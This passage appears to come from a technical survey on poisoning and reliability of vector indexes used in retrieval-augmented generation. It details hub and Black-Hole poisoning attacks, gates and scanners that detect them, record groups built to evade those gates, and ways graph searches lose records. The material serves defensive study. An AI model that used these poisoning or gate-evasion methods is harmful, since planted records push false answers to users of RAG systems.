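The attack was weaker when both the query and the stored items were images. In a gallery of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Images resemble other images far more than they resemble captions, so the hub had to outrank closer matches. A text index searched with text questions is probably closer to this case.

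### Why the centre of a cluster attracts queries

Suppose every vector in a cluster has length 1 and the mean of these vectors has length m. Each vector is the sum of the shared mean and its own deviation from that mean. These deviations cancel out on average when two members are compared, so the expected cosine similarity between them is m².

An attacker can scale the cluster's mean vector from length m to length 1 and store it as a record. The expected cosine similarity between this record and a member of the cluster is m²/m, or m, while that between two members is m². If m is 0.7, these values are 0.70 and 0.49. A query about the cluster's subject usually has a vector much like a member's, so the attacker's record is closer to it than a typical genuine record is.

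However, a search returns the closest records rather than typical ones, so the centre won't reach the top ten if ten members have a similarity to the query above 0.7. Its advantage is therefore greatest where records are sparse and few queries have a close match.

Under Euclidean distance, the attacker doesn't need to scale the mean. The mean's squared distance to a member averages 1 − m², or 0.51 in the example, which is half the average squared distance between two members. Under the inner product, an unscaled mean scores only m², no better than a typical member. But if the operator doesn't enforce normalisation, the attacker can raise the score as much as necessary by lengthening the vector.

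### The Black-Hole Attack

In April 2026, Li and colleagues, who also planted the "@@@" backdoor, published an attack that exploits this geometry. The attacker copies the stored vectors, or takes a public dataset on a similar subject, and divides the data into clusters. The attacker then computes the mean of each cluster and adds a little random noise to produce several slightly different copies. Finally, the attacker attaches harmful text to the copies and writes them into the index, without needing to know any queries.

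Li and colleagues tested this Black-Hole Attack on indexes of 100,000 vectors. They added 1,000 poisoned vectors (1%), divided among 100 clusters in proportion to cluster size, an average of ten per cluster. The ranges below cover three datasets.

| Embedding model | Poisoned share of top ten places, exact search | Retrieval success rate, exact search | Poisoned share of top ten places, HNSW | Retrieval success rate, HNSW |
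|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 81–94% | 94–99.9% | 81–94% | 94–99% |
| BGE | 71–95% | 88–99% | 72–95% | 88–99.5% |
| GTE | 58–73% | 77–87% | 40–70% | 53–84% |

The other two index types were IVF with full vectors and IVF with product quantization. In both, poisoned vectors took slightly more places than in exact search. For BGE on Natural Questions with product quantization, the paper reports that poisoned vectors took 92% of the places and correct records took another 18%, which adds up to more than 100%, so one of these figures must be wrong. Adjacent results in the paper suggest that the true poisoned share was about 82%.

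On MS MARCO, the HNSW index for GTE had a recall of only 22.82% before any poisoning, although Li and colleagues aimed for about 90%. The attack lowered it to 20.90%. This drop looks harmless only because the index was already missing more than three quarters of the nearest records, so the low HNSW results for GTE don't show that the graph resisted the attack.

The attack did less damage with fewer poisoned vectors. With 100 (0.1%), about one per cluster, it took 19% to 31% of the top ten places in exact search with Contriever, and with 500 it took 48% to 70%. Using 1,500 was practically no better than using 1,000, probably because ten copies per cluster are already enough to fill a top ten. The attack took only about 30% of the places when all 1,000 vectors were at the centre of the whole collection instead of in separate clusters.

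The attack also worsened the answers from LongRAG, a RAG system. The F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer's, fell by roughly half on two of three question sets and from 20.9 to 3.2 on the third.

The attacker must either write vectors directly or persuade the operator to import them. Since no text produced these vectors, the re-embedding check would probably expose them.

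### Testing the theorem behind the attack

Li and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about when a record is closer to the centre than to any other record. It assumes that the n vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Let V be their total variance over all dimensions, L the largest variance in any one direction, and W the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's main directions. For a failure probability δ, the condition is

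2(V − 2√(W t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(V + 2√(W t₁) + 2L t₁),

where t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and the right side is an upper limit on its squared distance to the centre. If the condition holds, the centre is closer with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

For one million vectors, Li and colleagues use V = 1.396, W = 0.00331 and L = 0.0108, and get 1.830 on the left side of the condition and 1.697 on the right. They give the failure probability as 0.1, but their values of t₁ = 3.69 and t₂ = 17.50 correspond to 0.05. At 0.1, t₁ would be 3.00 and t₂ would be 16.81, giving 1.848 on the left and 1.660 on the right, so the condition still holds.

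A bigger problem for the theorem is that it doesn't match measurements on real texts. With the same variances, the condition also holds for 100,000 vectors, so the centre should be closer than any neighbour for at least 95% of records. When Li and colleagues tested three BGE models on 100,000 real texts, this was true for between 39% and 66% of records under Euclidean distance, down from 99% in the smallest databases. Real texts cluster by subject, so many have a much closer neighbour than they would under a Gaussian distribution.

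The calculation and the measurement may also describe different kinds of vectors. Vectors of length 1 have a total variance of 1 − m², which can't exceed 1, so a value of 1.396 must come from unnormalised vectors.

The pull of cluster centres held up better, staying above 84% under Euclidean distance and above 74% under cosine distance at every database size. However, these clusters contained about 100 vectors each, compared with about 1,000 in the attack. To find out how exposed an index is, an operator should count how many typical queries are closer to their cluster's centre than to any stored record.

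### Scoring a record before it enters

In *When Global Gating Is Enough* (June 2026), Pathak and Sharma propose an admission gate that scores each new record before any query can return it. The gate uses sentinels, which are realistic queries that the operator keeps for testing. For each sentinel, it stores the similarity between that query and its k-th nearest record, with k = 10 in the tests. If a new record's similarity to the sentinel exceeds this threshold, the record would enter the sentinel's top ten.

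The hub score is the share of sentinels whose threshold the record exceeds:

h(d) = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[⟨d, qⱼ⟩ > τⱼ]

Here d is the new record's vector, M is the number of sentinels, and qⱼ and τⱼ are the vector and threshold of sentinel j. The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. The following example uses four sentinels and invented similarities.

| Sentinel query | Threshold | Ladder manual | Planted hub |
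|---|---|---|---|
| How far should a ladder lean? | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| When is income tax due? | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| How long does an apple pie bake? | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| What lowers blood pressure? | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Hub score | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The manual matches the ladder question better than the hub does, but the hub scores higher because it narrowly exceeds three thresholds.

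A suspicious score is tiny when there are thousands of sentinels. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 texts, mostly on finance and biomedicine. They set the cut-off at 0.0007 so that the gate would quarantine 1% of 5,000 ordinary documents. At that cut-off, a record is quarantined if it would enter the top ten for about four sentinels (0.0007 × 5,571 = 3.9). An average record is in the top ten for 0.56 sentinels (5,571 × 10 / 100,000), so the cut-off is about seven times the average.

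It is unclear what happens to a record with exactly four, whose score of 0.00072 also rounds to 0.0007. The paper's text describes admitting a record whose score equals the cut-off, but its algorithm quarantines it. Operators can avoid this ambiguity by storing the cut-off as a whole number of sentinels.

### What the gate catches and what it delays

Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on hubs optimised directly as vectors and on hubs made from text. They made the text hubs with a token-replacement program called HotFlip, which again produced meaningless text.

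| Records tested | Share quarantined |
|---|---|
| Vector hubs aimed at queries in general | 100% |
| Vector hubs aimed at one topic, main setting | 100% |
| Text hubs aimed at one topic | 91% on average over five runs, 79% in the worst |
| Natural hubs already in the collection | 86% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 0% |

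The 86% is the gate's main practical drawback. Pathak and Sharma defined natural hubs as the 1% of documents that appeared in results most often, so they may include some of the collection's most useful texts. High scores don't distinguish them from planted hubs, because both attract many queries. The gate should send records to a reviewer rather than delete them. At the rate for random documents, an operator who added 100,000 texts would have about 1,200 to review, most of them probably natural hubs.

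A record's source can help the reviewer decide, but it is a poor substitute for the gate. If an operator rejected every document from an untrusted source, the trusted list would have to include at least 99% of legitimate sources to keep false alarms at 1%, because the policy would reject every legitimate document from the rest. That is realistic for a company that indexes only its own manuals, but not for one that indexes the web.

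The gate's success also depends on the embedding model. With e5-large, it caught only 58% of the vector hubs aimed at one topic, compared with 100% for four other models. It could also miss a hub in an isolated subject with few sentinels, as happened with a collection of COVID-19 papers that had only 50 queries. Operators should add sentinels for sensitive subjects even if users rarely ask about them.

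Separate thresholds for each topic didn't help. They caught 85% of the text hubs on average, compared with 91% for the single threshold. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the way most embedding models place all texts within a narrow cone of directions, so a record that attracts many queries on one topic usually attracts some on others too.

Running the gate takes little time. Adding a document took 29.3 milliseconds, of which 26.4 went to the embedding model. Scoring took 0.18 milliseconds and updating the sentinels' thresholds took 0.72, so the gate accounted for 3.1% of the total. The scoring time stayed roughly the same up to one million records, because it depends on the number of sentinels rather than the size of the index. The overhead was larger when eight threads added documents whose vectors were already computed, with the gate reducing the number of documents added per second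 by 29%.

An operator can maintain the thresholds with HNSW instead of exact search. This changed 1.2% of the decisions, mostly for natural hubs near the cut-off, and none of the decisions about attacks.

Pathak and Sharma didn't test the gate on the Black-Hole Attack. If 5,571 sentinels were spread evenly over 100 clusters, each cluster would have about 56, so a centre that ranked high for most of its cluster's queries would easily exceed the cut-off. But an intruder who writes directly to the index bypasses the gate, so operators also need to check the records already stored.

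### Scanning the records already stored

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for hubs in an existing index. It runs thousands of test queries and counts how often each record appears in the top 20, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. The test queries are a mix of stored vectors and cluster centres, and the operator can add real queries.

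The scanner then scores how unusual each count is, using the median and the median distance from it because a large hub inflates the mean and standard deviation. Suppose seven records have counts of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 41. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 13.5, so the last record is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3 and the median distance from it is 1. With the usual scaling factor of 1.4826, the last record scores 38/1.4826, or 25.6.

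Three further tests check whether a record appears for queries from many unrelated clusters, whether it keeps appearing when the queries change slightly, and whether the index contains near-copies of it. In two image collections of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs each, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. These results are a best case because the attacks were not designed to evade the scanner.

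A scan that sends a fixed number of records to review can miss a hub aimed at one subject. Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs alongside 15 harmless records that were popular across all subjects. The harmless records filled all ten places on the review list, so the scan found none of the hubs. When the researchers used only queries on the targeted subject, it found all ten. This doesn't contradict Pathak and Sharma's result on topic thresholds, because the general scan scored the hubs well above nearly all ordinary records. They missed the list only because the harmless popular records scored higher. A gate with a fixed score cut-off has no limit on how many records it can quarantine.

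To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned one million web passages with no planted hubs. All the passages on the review list scored below 10, while the hubs in the smaller tests scored between 13 and 17. That gap supports a fixed alarm level of about 10, but the passages and hubs came from different collections. It is safer for operators to plant a few harmless hubs in a copy of their own index and see where they rank.

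In Cisco's announcement of the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend checking any flagged document for malicious content. The scanner works with Faiss, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks that attract few queries or adapt to its tests. Neighbour counts detected none of the Hub–Satellite documents that Chen and colleagues planted in an index of two million.

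Li and colleagues tested a simpler scan against their own attack. It uses 1% of the stored vectors as test queries, counts how often each vector appears in the results, and removes any with more than twice the median count among vectors that appear at least once. The poisoned share of the top ten fell from 94% to 1.1% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 1.1% on MS MARCO, but only from 83% to 32% on Natural Questions. They attribute the weaker result to natural hubs. On clean data, the scan removed about 0.1% of the vectors and barely changed the results. With exact search, an index ten times larger needs a hundred times as many comparisons, because there are ten times as many test queries and each is compared with ten times as many vectors.

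### How long a bad record stays visible

A nightly scan can leave a bad record in the results for most of a day. The gate avoids this delay because it takes less than a millisecond. A check by a language model or a person takes longer, so the operator must decide whether users can see the record until that check finishes.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested showing new records in search results at once, then hiding any that hadn't passed the check by a deadline. A separate program enforces the deadline, so a backlog of checks can't postpone it. With such a backlog, poisoned records appeared in a median of 34 results without the deadline and 7 with it. Keeping records hidden until they passed eliminated this exposure, but clean records took up to 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds.

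For manuals or company policies, avoiding exposure to unchecked records is worth a wait of a few seconds. Provisional visibility makes more sense for news or live incident reports, although a clean record can disappear at the deadline and return only when its check is finished. In either arrangement, a poisoned record that passes the check by mistake stays visible.

### Changing the vectors to suppress hubs

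An operator can transform all the vectors or scores so that central records lose their advantage, instead of looking for individual hubs. Li and colleagues tried four such methods against the Black-Hole Attack, using exact search with Contriever. The last column shows how much of the original top ten remained after the transformation.

| Method | What it changes | Poisoned share of top ten places | Original top ten still returned |
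|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81–94% | 100% |
| Z-score normalisation | Gives every dimension the same mean and spread | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring and scaling | Subtracts the overall mean, then scales each vector to length 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | Spreads the vectors more evenly while trying to keep neighbours together | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| TCPR | Removes from each query the direction of its neighbours' centre | 0.1% | 1–2% |

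TCPR removed nearly all the poison but also replaced nearly all the genuine results. Centring and scaling offered the best balance, though it changed between a quarter and two fifths of the results. The comparison shows only whether results changed, so some of the replacements may have been just as relevant. An operator considering this method should test it with questions whose correct documents are known.

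Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which adjusts scores instead of vectors. It compares each record's similarity to the current query with its similarity to a bank of typical queries, and marks down records that are close to many queries in the bank. General hubs ranked first for 85.1% of queries without the method and 0% with it. But hubs aimed at a single cluster of related queries still ranked first for 95.3% of those queries, down from 100%, because the bank contained few similar queries.

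These figures assume that the operator recalculates the adjustments after every new record. Zhang and colleagues consider this too much computation for large indexes that change constantly. If the operator recalculates only occasionally, new hubs go unadjusted until the next update, the same weakness that periodic scans have.

### Groups of records that pass the gate

An attacker targeting a single query doesn't need a hub. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma attack their own gate by placing ten records close to a target query but at slightly different angles from it. The gate admits all ten because each would appear for too few sentinels to reach the cut-off. Together, the records took an average of 9.96 of the target's top ten places in exact search and 9.9 in an HNSW index of 100,000 records.

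For about half of the queries, a record with the same vector as the query passes the gate. The other queries lie near too many sentinels, so the attacker moves the record slightly away from the average direction of all queries. Among records that needed this adjustment, the median cosine similarity to the target query was still 0.986. The tenth genuine result typically had a similarity of only about 0.68, so the attacker could usually move a record much further and still place it in the top ten.

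The attack also works with ordinary text. Pathak and Sharma wrote passages that repeated the query's words and stated a meaningless code as the correct answer. The gate admitted all ten passages, and the language model repeated the code for 88% of the target questions. The passages had slightly lower perplexity than genuine texts, so a fluency filter would not have stopped them. They have nearly the same form as the passages in PoisonedRAG, so operators shouldn't expect the gate to stop that attack either.

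An operator can respond by checking records in groups. Pathak and Sharma measured how similar the records in each upload were to one another and how many sentinels they shared. These checks caught tightly packed groups, but an attacker who spread the records further apart still kept an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 10% didn't lower that number. If the index is stored on several machines and each checks only its own uploads, the attacker can send one record to each machine, and none of them will detect a group.

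Pathak and Sharma argue that no check based only on the new vectors and the sentinels can reliably distinguish attacks from legitimate uploads, because a legitimate upload on a niche subject can look like an attack. They prove that the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the statistical difference between attacks and legitimate uploads. If the two have identical distributions, no check can do better than guessing.

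Attacks and legitimate uploads may not be identical in practice. A trained classifier caught only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when the researchers moved some groups of legitimate uploads to the same kind of position as the attacks. It separated attacks perfectly from real groups of documents in their natural positions, including groups on niche subjects. The limit on detection therefore depends on how often genuine uploads land where the moved ones did, which the experiments don't establish. The proof also doesn't cover checks that use a record's source or read its text.

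Pathak and Sharma got better results by watching how people used the records after admission. Their detector flags a query if recently added records dominate its results and almost no other query retrieves them. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads on new subjects, it caught every attack at a 1% false-alarm rate. An attacker could respond by adding records slowly, choosing a popular question, or sending fake queries to make the records look useful. The detector also can't flag poisoned records until a query retrieves them, so the first person to ask the question may still get the false answer.

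## Find out when graph search misses the nearest record

Screening controls which records enter an index, but it can't ensure that a search will find them. In a graph index such as HNSW, a search finds a record only if a chain of links leads to it. A genuine record can therefore disappear from the results while its text, vector and metadata stay intact. An intruder can cause this by editing links, but ordinary insertions and deletions can cause it too.

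### Cut one link

Suppose an intruder deletes T from D's neighbour list in the five-record chain A–B–C–D–T and changes nothing else. A search for (10, 0) still reaches D, but D's only remaining neighbour is C, which is farther from the query than D is, so the search returns D instead of T.

T still links to D, but no record now links to T. Raising efSearch makes the search examine more records, but it still can't reach T. Exact search still finds T, and a hash of D's neighbour list would reveal the edit.

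### Insert a record, then remove it

Approved changes can have the same effect. Restore D's link to T, then insert a new record X at (9.5, 0.2).

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| D and X | 0.54 |
| X and T | 0.58 |
| D and T | 1.12 |
| C and D | 3.00 |
| C and X | 3.51 |

X links to D and T, and both add X to their own lists. D now has three neighbours, but the limit is two, so HNSW applies the selection rule to D's list again. It keeps X, the nearest, and C, which is closer to D than to X. It drops T, because T is closer to X than to D. A search for (10, 0) still returns T, but it now goes through A, B, C and D and can reach T only through X.

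If a program erases X and the links to it without repairing the graph, D has only C left as a neighbour. The search stops at D again and misses T. This time no intruder has edited a link, and an operator who approved both changes would have signed the resulting hashes.

Many systems only mark X as deleted. Searches still pass through X but leave it out of the results, so T stays reachable. However, X keeps using memory, and the risk returns when the system reclaims that space.

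An attacker might try to hide a record by adding another beside it and later getting the new one deleted. The toy graph makes this look easier than it is because its records have at most two links each. With M = 16, a record can have up to 32 links on the base layer, and most records probably have several others linking to them.

### How many records disappear after updates

Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, measured these losses in hnswlib, which can replace a record marked as deleted with a new one. When it does, it chooses new neighbour lists for the old record's neighbours from candidates up to two links away. This drops some existing links, and a record can lose its last incoming link.

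The researchers deleted and reinserted a random 5% of SIFT, a collection of image vectors, in each round. After about 3,000 rounds, 3–4% of the records were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Raising efSearch didn't restore recall. However, 3,000 rounds replace each record about 150 times, far more than would happen in a collection of manuals. The test also never deleted a record that was already unreachable, so losses could only accumulate. In a live index, updating an unreachable record would normally give it new links.

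*Robust HNSW Vector Retrieval under Dynamic Product Updates via Local Rewiring* (Sengupta, 2026) tested a more realistic amount of change by updating 10% of the records in each of three collections. In an index of 100,000 Amazon products, hnswlib's method made 26 more products unreachable, 21 of them electronics. On a million SIFT vectors, it lost about three times as many records as Sengupta's method, which reconnects an updated record's neighbours through one of them, chosen at random.

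Average recall did not reveal the problem. Of the three update methods Sengupta compared, hnswlib's lost the most records but reduced recall the least. The 26 products were only 0.026% of the catalogue, but one was a gaming monitor that customers could no longer find through the index, however precisely they described it.

The two papers disagree about new indexes. Xiao and colleagues consider unreachable records extremely unlikely before any updates, but Sengupta found about 100 per collection with a slightly looser selection rule than HNSW's usual one. Stricter settings left around 10,000 records unreachable. The numbers probably depend heavily on the software, so operators should count unreachable records in their own index.

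Xiao and colleagues define an unreachable record as one with no incoming links, so their count can miss some lost records. If T and another lost record linked to each other, both would have an incoming link, but a search would find neither. Sengupta's count would include both because it covers every record that can't be reached from the entry point.

### Why systems postpone repairs

*DGAI* (2025) describes the usual repair, which connects the records that linked to the deleted one with those it linked to. In the example, this would restore D's link to T. Finding D is difficult because a record stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones. The program needs a separate list of incoming links or has to scan every neighbour list, as *MERIT* (2026) points out. Many systems therefore mark records as deleted first and repair the graph in batches.

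Test queries are useful for detecting lost records, but a fixed schedule appears to be just as good for timing repairs to the graph. The first version of *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) reported that repairing the graph when recall on a few test queries fell worked better than a fixed schedule for the same amount of repair. The corrected version withdraws this claim because the advantage came from an error in calculating the baseline.

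Xiao and colleagues keep lost records searchable without rebuilding the whole graph. They query the main index for as many results as it has records, put every record it fails to return into a small backup index, and search both indexes for each query. In their tests, they rebuilt the backup after 40,000 replacements, so a record lost just after a rebuild can stay missing until the next rebuild.

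### A two-dimensional trap

A search can also miss a record that other records link to. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, designed points in a plane that cause this in the graph indexes HNSW, NSG and DiskANN. Their HNSW example with about a million records looks like this.

| Part | Records | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Large grid | 800,000 | Lower right corner at (−12,000, 12,000) |
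| Near grid | 100,000 | Upper right corner at (−10,000, 0) |
| Far grid | 100,000 | Lower left corner at (0, 10,000) |
| Chains joining the grids | 4,400 | One record about every 5 units |
| Correct answers | 5 | Close together around (0, 1,000) |
| Query | – | (−4,000, 0) |

The correct answers are about 4,120 away from the query, the near grid is at least 6,000 away and the far grid is more than 10,000 away. When HNSW builds the graph, the far grid gets links to the answers, but the near grid doesn't. A search that reaches the near grid would have to move away from the query to find the answers. Because it always examines the closest candidates first, it works through the whole near grid before trying the far one. If efSearch is below 100,000, records from the near grid fill the list of best results and the search stops.

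Indyk and Xu tested 20 collection sizes from 100,000 to two million records, building HNSW with M = 64 and efConstruction = 200. At most sizes, HNSW and NSG had to examine at least 10% of the records to reach good recall. With efSearch set to 10% of the collection, average recall for the five nearest records was only 0.1 for HNSW and 0.27 for NSG. DiskANN's usual fast construction method scored zero on its version of the trap. For a million records, 10% means an efSearch of 100,000, while Elliott and Clark listed product defaults between 10 and 128.

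Indyk and Xu made the near grid a tenth of each collection, so the search effort grows in proportion to the collection. If efSearch is fixed at 100, a near grid of a few hundred records should be enough to stop the search. This makes the trap more relevant to poisoning than a grid of that proportion suggests. However, an attacker would also need the right gaps and links around the target, whereas Indyk and Xu chose the position of every record, including the correct answers.

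Missing the nearest record isn't always serious. In this example, the closest record in the near grid is only about 1.5 times as far from the query as the correct answers. But when Indyk and Xu moved the query and the correct answers closer together, the records returned were many times farther from the query than the correct answers.

### A guarantee for one way of building the graph

DiskANN also has a slow construction method, for which Indyk and Xu proved a guarantee. For each record, it considers every other record as a possible neighbour and uses a looser version of HNSW's selection rule. It rejects a candidate only if the candidate is more than α times closer to an accepted neighbour than to the record being linked, where α is greater than 1. As a result, every record either links directly to a given target or links to another record at least α times closer to that target.

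Let r be the distance from the query to the nearest record, and let the search be at a record whose distance from the query is s. That record is at most s + r from the nearest one, so one of its links leads to within (s + r)/α of it. The search's next record is therefore at most

(s + r)/α + r

from the query. With α = 2, r = 1 and a starting distance of 100, the bound falls to 51.5, then 27.25, then about 15.1, and eventually approaches 3. In general, it approaches r(α + 1)/(α − 1), so with α = 2 the search ends up at a record no more than about three times as far away as the nearest. Indyk and Xu also constructed a case in which the search can't do better than this ratio without examining nearly the whole collection.

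A factor-of-three guarantee is weak for text embeddings. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so if the nearest record is more than 2/3 away from the query (a cosine similarity below about 0.78), every record in the index satisfies the guarantee. With α = 1.2, a common setting, the factor rises to 11. HNSW's rule corresponds to α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, so the proof doesn't cover it.

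On the trap for DiskANN, the slow method built a graph in which the search found the exact nearest record in at most two steps. But the method took several hundred hours for collections above 100,000 records. The bound on the number of links per record grows as (4α)ᵈ, where d measures how many independent directions the data actually vary in. With α = 2 and d = 10, the bound is about a billion, so the proof guarantees little about search speed in complex data.

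### Start the search closer to the answer

Starting the search at a different record can also avoid the trap. In *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Adaptive Entry Point Selection*, Oguri and Matsui (2024) divide the collection into K clusters and save the record nearest to the centre of each. The program compares a query with these K records and starts the search at the closest.

They tested this on the million-record traps for NSG and DiskANN. With the usual fixed entry point, NSG found no correct answers until the search list held 18,000 records, and DiskANN needed 100,000. With 128 possible entry points, NSG found correct answers with a list of 10. DiskANN needed 256 entry points and a list of 50. Both indexes answered queries about 350 times faster than with the shortest lists that had worked with a fixed entry point.

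With fewer entry points, the method failed because the cluster centres all lay in and around the large grids. A centre fell on the small group of correct answers only when there were enough centres. The method could therefore miss a small group in a collection with many such groups. It also isn't designed for layered indexes such as HNSW.

### Why four vectors look the same from everywhere

Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues (2026), in *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search*, proved in October that no choice of links or entry point solves the problem for every collection. Their argument is easiest to see with four vectors at right angles to one another, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4:

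x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 2, 0, 0), x₃ = (0, 0, 3, 0), x₄ = (0, 0, 0, 4).

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of them is the sum of their squared lengths.

| Query | To x₁ | To x₂ | To x₃ | To x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| x₃ | 10 | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| x₄ | 17 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

Apart from the zeros, the distances in every row increase from left to right, so whichever vector is the target, x₁ is the closest of the others, then x₂, and so on. A graph search chooses its next step only by comparing distances, so searches for x₃ and x₄ take the same steps until one of them finds its target. In the chain A–B–C–D–T, by contrast, moving from C to D shows that the search is getting closer to T.

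With n such vectors, a search for a stored record must compute at least n/4 distances for at least three quarters of the possible targets. Adding links doesn't help, because the search has to compute the distance to every neighbour it finds. Accepting approximate answers doesn't help either, because the query is itself a stored record, so the nearest distance is zero and so is any multiple of it. Daliri and colleagues extend the proof to layered graphs such as HNSW and to cosine similarity.

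The example needs as many dimensions as records. An index of a million vectors with 768 numbers each can contain at most 768 non-zero vectors at right angles to one another, so this proof doesn't show that searching such an index must be slow.

Daliri and colleagues also prove a weaker result for random vectors, where the number of dimensions only has to grow with the logarithm of n. If a search stops as soon as it can't get closer, like HNSW with efSearch = 1, and must be able to find every stored record, the entry point needs nearly √n links. That is about 1,000 links for a million records, ignoring constants. The entry point needs this many because around √n records lie close to it, and each link from it leads closer to only a few of them. Whether a similar limit applies to wider searches is an open question.

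### Add points that only guide the search

The limit no longer applies if the graph may contain Steiner points, extra points that guide the search but never appear in the results. Daliri and colleagues place them so that each step tests which side of a boundary the query is on. Together, these tests lead the search to a small group of records likely to be near the query.

If a search may return a record up to c times as far away as the nearest, its time grows roughly as n^(1/(c−1)), where n is the number of records. For c = 3 and a million records, that is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For c = 2, it is about a million, which is no better than checking every record. The graph for c = 3 would also need around a billion Steiner points, so the result shows what is possible in theory but isn't a practical design.

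Daliri and colleagues also tried a simpler version, adding cluster centres to a DiskANN graph. On GloVe-200, a collection of word vectors, adding 5% more points cut distance computations by about 25% at the same recall for the single nearest record. Search often improved on other collections too, but not always. The Black-Hole Attack also adds records at cluster centres, so an operator who uses Steiner points must make sure searches never return them and the index's hashes cover them.

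### Evidence from real embeddings

Indyk and Xu stress that their worst-case results are compatible with the good scores of graph indexes on standard benchmarks. The results don't show that HNSW usually fails, and they leave open whether someone could cause similar failures in real collections by choosing the queries carefully.

Some real collections show milder problems. Oguri and Matsui tested NSG on eight collections of a million vectors, most of them real. Better entry points made searches 1.2 to 2.3 times faster on all eight. They also raised recall for the ten nearest records by 0.01 to 0.04 on three collections of image embeddings, two of which used text as queries. A fixed entry point had therefore missed some records, but far fewer than in the traps.

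For most operators, records lost after updates are probably a more immediate concern than the theoretical limits. Sengupta observed such losses in real product embeddings after ordinary changes, without an attacker. Given the worst cases, good recall on one collection may not carry over to another, or to queries that an attacker chooses.

### Queries that learn from earlier answers

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) is an older form of ANN search that groups similar vectors into buckets. Unlike cryptographic hash functions, its hash functions are meant to give similar inputs the same value. In the version for strings of bits, each of several tables uses the bits at a few randomly chosen positions. The search compares a record with the query only if the two match at all the chosen positions in at least one table.

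*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) shows how an attacker can work out those positions from the answers. Suppose the attacker knows that the record is 00000000, but not that one table uses positions 2 and 5 and another uses positions 5 and 7.

The attacker starts with a query identical to the record and flips bits 1, 7 and 2 in turn. The record disappears from the results after the last flip, so position 2 must matter to every table that still matched. The attacker starts again with only bit 2 flipped, then flips bits 4, 8 and 7. The record disappears again, this time because of position 7. The attacker then submits 01000010, which differs from the record in only two bits but matches it in neither table, so the search misses the record.

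Random testing would take about a million queries on average to find a failure in an index that fails on one query in a million. The number of queries the attack needs scales with the logarithm of a million, about 20, multiplied by another logarithm that depends on the search radius. The proof requires a target record far from all the others. On real collections, which lacked such records, Kapralov and colleagues could reliably make the index miss the target only with queries much farther from it than the distance at which the index is supposed to find it.

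The attack depends on the structure of LSH and doesn't carry over directly to HNSW. But it shows that a low failure rate on ordinary queries is weak evidence of a low failure rate on queries that someone adapts to earlier answers.

*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of LSH that withstand an attacker who chooses both the collection and every query. One returns a random record from those close enough to the query, so the answers reveal little about the hash tables. Two keep many copies of the index and add noise when combining information from them, which hides the random choices in each copy. The fourth uses enough hash tables to make it very likely that every possible query works.

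The table below compares their resource use with that of ordinary LSH on strings of bits, for a million records, a million queries and answers up to twice the search radius away. The figures are rough because they come from putting these numbers into the paper's formulas without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Search time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among close records | About the same, plus time for crowded regions | About the same |
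| Copies for separate groups of records | 40 times | 160 times |
| Copies for separate ranges of distance | 19 times | 19,000 times |
| Enough tables for every possible query | About the same | Multiplied by the number of bits per vector |

An attacker who can add records can slow down the random choice, the method that seems to need the fewest resources. The extra time depends on the ratio of records within twice the search radius to records within the radius, so the attacker can increase it by placing many records just outside the radius. The methods that use copies avoid this weakness but need far more storage.

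None of these guarantees covers HNSW. The operator can keep records that would be dangerous to miss, such as safety warnings, in a small separate index and use exact search there. Exact search doesn't depend on graph links, which can be lost, or on hidden random choices, which an attacker could discover.

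## What poisoned documents do inside an HNSW graph: the Hub–Satellite experiment

A graph search can lose records, but an attacker may also be able to make records easier to find. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of this idea, in which the attacker can only publish documents that the operator later adds to the index. Their attack, Hub–Satellite, put at least one poisoned document in the top five for most questions on a topic, although the links in the graph account for only a small part of that success.

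### Older attacks in a larger index

Chen and colleagues first measured how well two existing attacks work as a collection of Wikipedia documents grows. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes texts for particular questions. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) describes an attack that tries to change the opinions a RAG system gives across many questions on one topic. For each topic, the researchers used 1,500 questions to build the poisoned documents and 5,000 new ones to test them.

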